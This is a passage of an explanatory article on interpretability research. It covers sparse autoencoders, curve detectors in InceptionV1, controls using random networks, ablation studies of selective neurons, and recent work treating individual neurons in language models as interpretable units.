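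Part of this is to be expected. K-means starts from groups of images that the network treats alike, so the images furthest along the resulting direction will probably look alike too. But the same group's experiment with pairs of neurons is harder to explain away. For every pair in the layer, they added the two neurons' activations, after putting them on a common scale, and calculated

synergy = score(a + b) − max[score(a), score(b)]

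Most pairs had a negative synergy, though a good fraction had a positive one. Adding neurons together at random therefore mostly makes them harder to interpret, as in the rotation experiment. The neurons that were already easy to interpret gained least from being paired. This would be expected if some neurons in a layer had a clear meaning alone and others made sense only together, but a score based on five images cannot show that the network uses the pairs.

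In copies of the network with random, untrained weights, the K-means directions also scored higher than the neurons, according to the paper's appendix. The higher scores therefore do not prove that training created those directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

K-means assigns each image to one group, but a photograph usually contains several features at once. A sparse autoencoder allows for this. It rebuilds each activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

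x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. This is nearly the same problem that Olshausen and Field solved in 1996, with a layer's activations in place of a patch of pixels. The difference is that a small network computes the amounts fᵢ in a single step, where they had to search for the best amounts for every patch. In the notation of *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a model trained on recordings of brain activity, the calculation is

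f(x) = ReLU( W(x − b) + c )

with W a table of weights and c a list of biases. The three detectors a, b and c from the example with two neurons and three features have exactly this form, each with its own row of weights and its own bias.

Training needs no labels. A program feeds in activations from many images and adjusts W, c, b and the directions to reduce the loss

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|

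where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the error. The second, the L1 penalty, makes it costly to have many active features, and λ sets how costly.

The penalty separates overlapping features. In the two-neuron example, feature C alone gives the activations (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder could rebuild this vector as 0.71 of A plus 0.71 of B, with a penalty of 1.41λ, or as C alone, with a penalty of λ, so it will learn to use C. But when A and B appear together, the activations are (1, 1), and using C alone again gives the smaller penalty, 1.41λ against 2λ. The method therefore still relies on the assumption that few features are present at once, and it makes the same mistake as the detector c when that assumption fails.

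The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. For C alone, with an amount f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2 rather than at f = 1. The TopK variant in *Beyond Black Boxes* avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest amounts. The researcher then has to choose k instead of λ, without knowing in advance how many features the layer has or how many are active in a given photograph.

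### Missing curve detectors

Sparse autoencoders became popular through work on language models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied them to InceptionV1, the network where the study of circuits began. She trained autoencoders on activations from the five early layers, using ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, until each autoencoder had processed about 5 billion activation vectors. Many positions, such as plain background, activate a layer only weakly, so she sampled positions in proportion to the strength of their activations.

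| Layer | Neurons | Features in the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 768 |
| mixed3a, 3 × 3 filters only | 128 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5 × 5 filters only | 96 | 768 |

The researcher chooses the number of features, so the last column does not show how many features the layers contain. To interpret a feature, Gorton made an optimized picture of it and looked at photographs from ten intervals between zero and its highest activation, which guards against judging it by its strongest examples alone.

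The curve detectors were the best test, because researchers know more about them than about any other family in the network. Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves from the 2020 study, varying orientation and radius. Some features closely matched the ten known neurons. Others filled several of the gaps in orientation between those neurons, responding to curves where no neuron does.

This improves on pictures of single neurons, because a researcher could have visualized all 480 neurons of mixed3b perfectly and still concluded that the network has no detector for curves at those angles. The result is also fairly robust, because the test measures responses to drawn curves of known shape and doesn't depend on someone's description of a picture. The test shows that the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum and a ReLU can read out, but it doesn't show whether later layers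 read it out that way.

Gorton also found neurons that split into simpler parts. Neuron 376 in mixed3b, the boundary detector that responds more when one side is fur, separated into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same orientation. Neuron 359, one of the "double curve" detectors, separated mainly into two curve detectors, one for each orientation, and another double curve detector.

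The leftover double curve could have been a real feature or a failure of the method. Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ, which strengthens the penalty. As λ increased, the highest activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curves rose. The penalty is lower when one feature describes a photograph of a single curve than when two do, so a stronger penalty should push out the double curve if it is redundant, and it seems to have done so. The experiment also shows how much the list of features depends on λ, which the researcher chooses. Cammarata, who argues that superposition is rare in this network, could also argue that a neuron for two curves is a valid feature and that the penalty split it.

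Gorton calls the paper a very early report. It gives examples but no count of how many features are interpretable or how many polysemantic neurons split cleanly, so the examples could be better than average.

Training on one group of filters was also a bigger simplification than Gorton had expected, because she had assumed that the neurons representing a feature would share a filter size. In a later experiment with all 480 neurons of mixed3b, the feature most concentrated in the neurons with 5 × 5 filters had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were over-represented among the concentrated features. Many other features were spread across filter sizes, so an autoencoder trained on one group would miss part of them.

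By 2026 researchers were using the method on much newer vision models. Colin and colleagues, for example, tested people on features from sparse autoencoders. The scores differed a good deal from one transformer to another, so an autoencoder doesn't make every network equally readable. The participants judged only autoencoder features, so the scores don't show whether these were easier to understand than the transformers' own neurons.

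### Readable features from random networks

If a sparse autoencoder gave clear features for a network that had learned nothing, clear features would be poor evidence that the method finds what a network learned in training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made copies of the models, replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on both versions. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description from example texts, then used the description to judge whether the right words were highlighted in other texts.

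In many settings, the random networks scored close to the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only for a control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones.

The features differed, however. In every layer of the random networks, a feature tended to fire for one particular word or word fragment. In the trained networks, features became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. The random networks' features are easy to describe because they are simple. Heap and colleagues suggest that the input may already consist of many sparse features and that random layers largely preserve this structure, or that random layers add some structure of their own, but they do not decide between the two explanations.

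Their experiment involved no images, but two results give good reason to expect something similar in vision. Klindt and colleagues found that directions were more interpretable than individual neurons even in untrained networks, and Olshausen and Field obtained oriented, edge-like patterns from photographs without a classifier. An autoencoder trained on the first layers of a random network might therefore produce neat edge detectors that come from the photographs. The objection is strongest for the features that are easiest to recognize.

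The concern that an autoencoder might find the same features in a random network is weaker for the curve detectors. Ten of them already exist as neurons, and the new ones continue the same sequence of orientations and respond to drawn curves, which are absent from the training photographs. But Gorton's paper does not test a copy of InceptionV1 with random weights. Running the drawn curves through such a copy would be an easy control. If its autoencoder also produced a full circle of curve detectors, finding the missing ones in the trained network would be much less impressive.

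### Specialized neurons in mouse cortex

Neuroscientists have also disagreed over single neurons. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the cortex of mice that turned a wheel to move a shape to the centre of a screen. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*. The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron responded to eight things, such as the side the shape appeared on, its contrast, the speed of the wheel and the mouse's licking. They then tested whether the neurons of a region fell into groups with similar responses more clearly than random data with the same averages and correlations would. Only primary sensory areas, such as those for vision and touch, showed such groups. Elsewhere most neurons responded to mixtures, and Stefano Fusi, one of the senior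 researchers, calls specialized neurons "the exceptions" in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. Yet a weighted sum of a region's neurons could separate the conditions of the task in almost every possible way, at more than 90% of the theoretical maximum in all areas. Similarly, an image classifier's first layers have readable neurons, while the neurons of its later layers make more sense in combination. The parallel is loose, because the eight variables describe one task, not the contents of images. The researchers' model also explained only 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity on average, so a neuron that looks mixed could be specialized for something that nobody measured.

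## What a neuron does to the rest of the network

Two neurons can have the same incoming weights, and therefore the same picture, yet have opposite effects. If a later cat detector has a weight of +1 on one and −1 on the other, an image that activates both raises the detector's input through the first and lowers it through the second. Feature visualization finds what makes a neuron fire by optimizing an image through only the layers up to that neuron, so the picture would stay the same if someone replaced every later layer.

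To find out how a neuron affects the rest of the network, researchers examine its outgoing weights, calculate how much it contributed to an output, or switch it off and see what goes wrong.

### Outgoing weights, attribution and ablation

Outgoing weights are the weights that later neurons apply to a neuron's output. Between early layers they are the same maps that circuit studies read, followed forwards instead of backwards. They are easiest to understand at the end of InceptionV1, where the averages of the last 1,024 channels feed straight into the label scores:

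sₖ = Σ wₖᵢ āᵢ + bₖ

Here āᵢ is the average of channel i over its grid, and wₖᵢ is its weight for label k. For example, a hypothetical channel with an average of 2 and weights of 0.5 for "tabby" and −0.3 for "sports car" adds 1 to the tabby score and subtracts 0.6 from the sports car score. Adding 1 to a label's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7 against any label whose score stays the same.

Further back, the path from a neuron to the labels passes through many ReLUs. Attribution estimates the contribution for one particular image by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the output s:

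attribution = aᵢ × ∂s/∂aᵢ

In the last layer, a neuron's attribution score for a label equals the amount the neuron added to that label's score. In earlier layers it is an approximation, because it treats everything after the neuron as linear. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* put attribution scores beside feature visualizations in 2018, so that readers could see both what a neuron responds to and how much it supported a label for a given photograph.

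Ablation means switching a neuron off, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at its average for every input, and measuring the effect on the rest of the network. It uses no linear approximation, but it can still miss a neuron's contribution when another neuron does the same job. The table shows the results of both methods for the edge detectors V and H from the earlier examples, with V = H = 1. The third later neuron's output cannot rise above 1.

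| Later neuron | Output | Attribution to V | Drop without V | Drop without V and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, V + H − 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(0, V + H − 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| min(1, V + H) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, V seems to have no effect by either method because H alone keeps the output at its limit. Removing both edge detectors removes the whole output.

### Do selective neurons matter?

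In 2018 ablation seemed to undermine the practice of studying single neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured how selective a neuron is with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5. An edge detector that averages 1.1 and 1.0 scores about 0.05.

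Morcos and colleagues then switched off one neuron at a time in three networks, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the digit network, a neuron's selectivity hardly predicted the damage from switching it off (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, switching off more selective neurons did less damage (−0.428), almost entirely because of the early layers. In the ImageNet network, switching off selective channels did no more harm than switching off others. They suggested that selective neurons might even be harmful, and that "finding optimal inputs for single units", which is what feature visualization does, may be misleading.

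Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and also measured the loss of accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

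Most of the disagreement comes from averaging over many classes. The Places test set has 200 photographs per class, or 73,000 in all. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms, 46 and 30 photographs, are serious for those two classes but lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. A neuron that matters to a few classes will therefore nearly always have little effect on average accuracy. For more than half of the neurons in that last convolutional layer, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing more selective neurons did more damage to the worst-hit class and less damage overall, so both studies can be right.

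Accuracy loss on the worst-hit class slightly overstates a neuron's importance to that class, because one of the 365 classes would come out worst even if removing the neuron only changed a few answers at random. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by ablating random directions in the same layer, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than ablating neurons did.

The networks also differed. Morcos and colleagues generally used batch normalization in their convolutional networks and found that it made neurons less selective. The Places AlexNet did not have it, and when Zhou and colleagues added it, single neurons carried less information about particular classes. Dropout, which switches off random channels during training, had a stronger effect in the layer where they applied it, and Network Dissection could match far fewer neurons there to a concept. How much one neuron matters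 therefore depends partly on how the network is trained.

Removing neurons one at a time cannot reveal that several do the same job, so Zhou and colleagues removed them in groups. At each step, they chose the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues also found selectivity beneficial when they removed neurons cumulatively, although their single ablations had agreed with Morcos.

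Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed selective neurons at all, because the network was trained with them in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training that raises or lowers selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), their follow-up work found that more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while less selectivity made them more robust to naturalistic changes in the images. The 2023 paper itself finds that selective neurons matter for learning in the first epochs of training, which ablating a finished network would not reveal.

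### What the ablations imply for pictures

For neurons in the late layers of Places, the classes that suffered most matched the photographs that activated the neuron, as with beds and bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues tested this match on a larger scale. They trained a simple classifier on neurons from three copies of AlexNet to predict which class each neuron mattered to most from how well its activations matched each Network Dissection concept. On two other copies, the classifier was right for 38.67% of the neurons, which is much better than the roughly 0.3% expected from guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most neurons.

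The warning from Morcos and colleagues about feature visualization goes beyond what their experiment shows, as they partly acknowledge, because they measured selectivity for classes, not features. An edge detector is highly selective for a feature but hardly selective for any class, since almost every photograph contains edges. It would score near zero on their index and could still be essential. In all three of their networks, ablations in early layers did more damage than ablations in later ones. *Selectivity considered harmful* also describes a 2018 study by Ukita, who found that removing neurons with a strong preference for one orientation hurt accuracy more than removing neurons with a weak preference. Orientation selectivity is more relevant than class selectivity for the edge detectors that feature visualization shows best.

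### The same word from unrelated texts

The distinction between what activates a neuron and what it does became central again in 2026, in language models. Researchers had largely given up on the neurons of these models because the texts that activated them seemed unrelated. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of the neurons in a recent model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata warns that this figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

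One of his examples is a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and also seemed to fire in unrelated contexts. In many of these, the next word turned out to be "boat". The tool missed the connection because it had looked only at the text before each firing.

Language models make a neuron's effect unusually easy to isolate. Like vision transformers, they keep a running total, here called x, for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In models such as Llama and Qwen, a neuron computes

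a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a × d to the running total. The lists g, u and d are fixed weights, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The factor with g acts as a gate. If g · x = 3 and u · x = −2, the activation is about −5.7. If g · x = −3 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only 0.3. Unlike a ReLU neuron, this one can have a large negative activation, in which case it adds the opposite of d.

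The vector d is the same for every text, and only the amount and the sign vary. It is therefore possible to ask what d does without looking at the texts that activate the neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, did this with the J-lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. It measures how small changes to the running total at one layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts, and stores the result in a table J. With U for the weights that turn the final total into a score for each token, the neuron's effect on the scores is roughly

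a × U J d

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving a neuron's output to other layers. The output kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

The main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model's output toward "John". It fires for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel (John). From the inputs alone, it looks as mixed as a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. An automatic description of the texts that activate it, the kind of description a lot of earlier research relied on, does not mention John.

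The 1% figure is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it concerns what a neuron adds at one moment. It therefore doesn't show that 99% of neurons fire for only one kind of text. The John neuron, for example, fires for at least two. The two Johns may have only their spelling in common, but that is a good reason for them to share a neuron in a model whose task is to predict the next word. The J-lens also expresses every effect in words, so it may poorly describe a neuron that mainly does something else, such as preparing an input for a later layer.

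Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

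### Sorting a neuron's firings by circuit

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each important firing of a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and called the result a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into "modes". Because the grouping depends on the connections, texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode, and similar texts can belong to different modes.

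Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the rest had a small number of modes. An appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a short description can cover a neuron's important firings.

They tested whether weak firings matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass through the model. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested it in three ways:

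- A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- The same kind of model simulated the neuron's strong activations, token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired after switching the neuron off.
- From the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

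The last test is close to feature visualization for text, except that a description guides the search instead of a gradient. It has the same weakness as other tests at the extremes. Random text is also an easy comparison, like the weakest photographs in the two-photograph task. The simulation is the most demanding of the three because it tests predictions of how strongly the neuron fires at each token and whether the rest of the model can work with those predictions.

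All of this depends on the texts used. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls the work interesting but asks which texts the collection contained and whether the descriptions would hold for nonsense, malicious prompts or patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. Safety research needs explanations that hold for unusual inputs, where a neuron's rare mode could matter most.

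### Circuits made of neurons

If language models spread their features over many neurons, circuits built from neurons should be much larger than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on a simple task in which Llama 3.1 8B had to complete phrases such as "The parents" with a verb that agrees in number ("are" rather than "is"). For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of examples to find the neurons with the highest attribution and 40 new pairs to test them.

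They scored a circuit C by fixing everything outside it at its average activation. Let m be the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, M the whole model and ∅ the model with every component under study fixed at its average. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A circuit that does the whole job scores 1. A second test held the circuit itself fixed and left the rest of the network running. The score should be near 0 if nothing outside the circuit can do the job. This checks for redundancy, the problem in the last row of the table of edge detectors.

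About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both scores, roughly matching the sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier comparisons to two choices. First, they measured neurons directly after the nonlinearity. Earlier work had measured a layer's output after the weights d had mixed the neurons together, which made circuits about 100 times larger. This agrees with the rotation experiment on AlexNet, where mixing a layer's neurons removed most of the match with human concepts. Second, they used a better attribution method, RelP, which replaces each nonlinearity with a linear step fitted to the current input before calculating the gradient.

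In a second experiment, the researchers asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used attribution to find 257 neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. For instance, weakening "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

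That is strong evidence that some single neurons have a readable effect. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and Arora and colleagues concede that even the full list is too long for a person to read comfortably. The connections are a bigger obstacle, because in the verb task it took a circuit of about 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness. The study also compares neurons with only two families of sparse autoencoders, one for Llama and one for Gemma models, on narrow tasks. It therefore shows that neurons can be as sparse, but doesn't establish that they are the best possible units.

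### More neurons in larger models

The figure of 92.2% from Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It found how many of the strongest activations each model has to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models had to keep a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

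| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. A claim that large models are sparse should specify whether it refers to the share or the number, because the share is relevant to whether most neurons are irrelevant to most inputs, while the number affects how much work it takes to explain one prediction.

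inneratom-ai also qualifies the original result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left alone another group that is always active. With that group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router's sorting of tokens, though inneratom-ai had not yet tested this on the Qwen model.

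These counts are consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, because keeping nearly all of a model's predictions intact takes many more neurons than choosing between "is" and "are". Similarly, an image classifier needs more neurons to assign 1,000 labels than to recognize bedrooms. Neither measurement shows whether the neurons are interpretable, since a neuron can have a clear function even if it is one of 286,000 active on a token.

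### From language back to images

The three language studies support the study of single neurons, including those in image classifiers, but their evidence comes from tracing connections and effects rather than from the input a neuron prefers. Their methods would be harder to apply to InceptionV1 in some ways. The network has no running total, so a neuron's outgoing weights lead only to the next layer, and researchers can't interpret those weights until they understand the neurons there. It also has 1,000 labels instead of a vocabulary. An edge detector affects the scores of nearly all of them, so its effect on the labels is less useful for understanding its role than its connections to curve and boundary detectors are.

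Vision transformers do have a running total, so they are the more natural place to try the same tools. CLIP would be especially suitable because it matches images to text.

A neuron's influence may be less concentrated in its extreme activations in vision models than in language models. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons in their language model exert most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their activation range. In the vision model ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found that the 10% of photographs that activate a channel most account for only 31% of its effect on the network. The two studies measured effects differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to ignore moderate activations in vision models. A description based on strong activations may leave out more of what a neuron does in a vision model than in a language model.

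Some experiments on vision networks already provide the right kind of evidence. Removing the bed neuron lowered accuracy on bedrooms, and removing InceptionV1's detector for right-facing dog heads lowered accuracy on animals that face right. The reinterpretation of mixed4e 55 as a V-shape detector rests largely on what activates it. Removing that neuron would show which labels lose accuracy and which neurons in mixed5a use its output. If the same later neurons used it for both cats and cars, that would be better evidence that it has a single job than looking at the pictures again.
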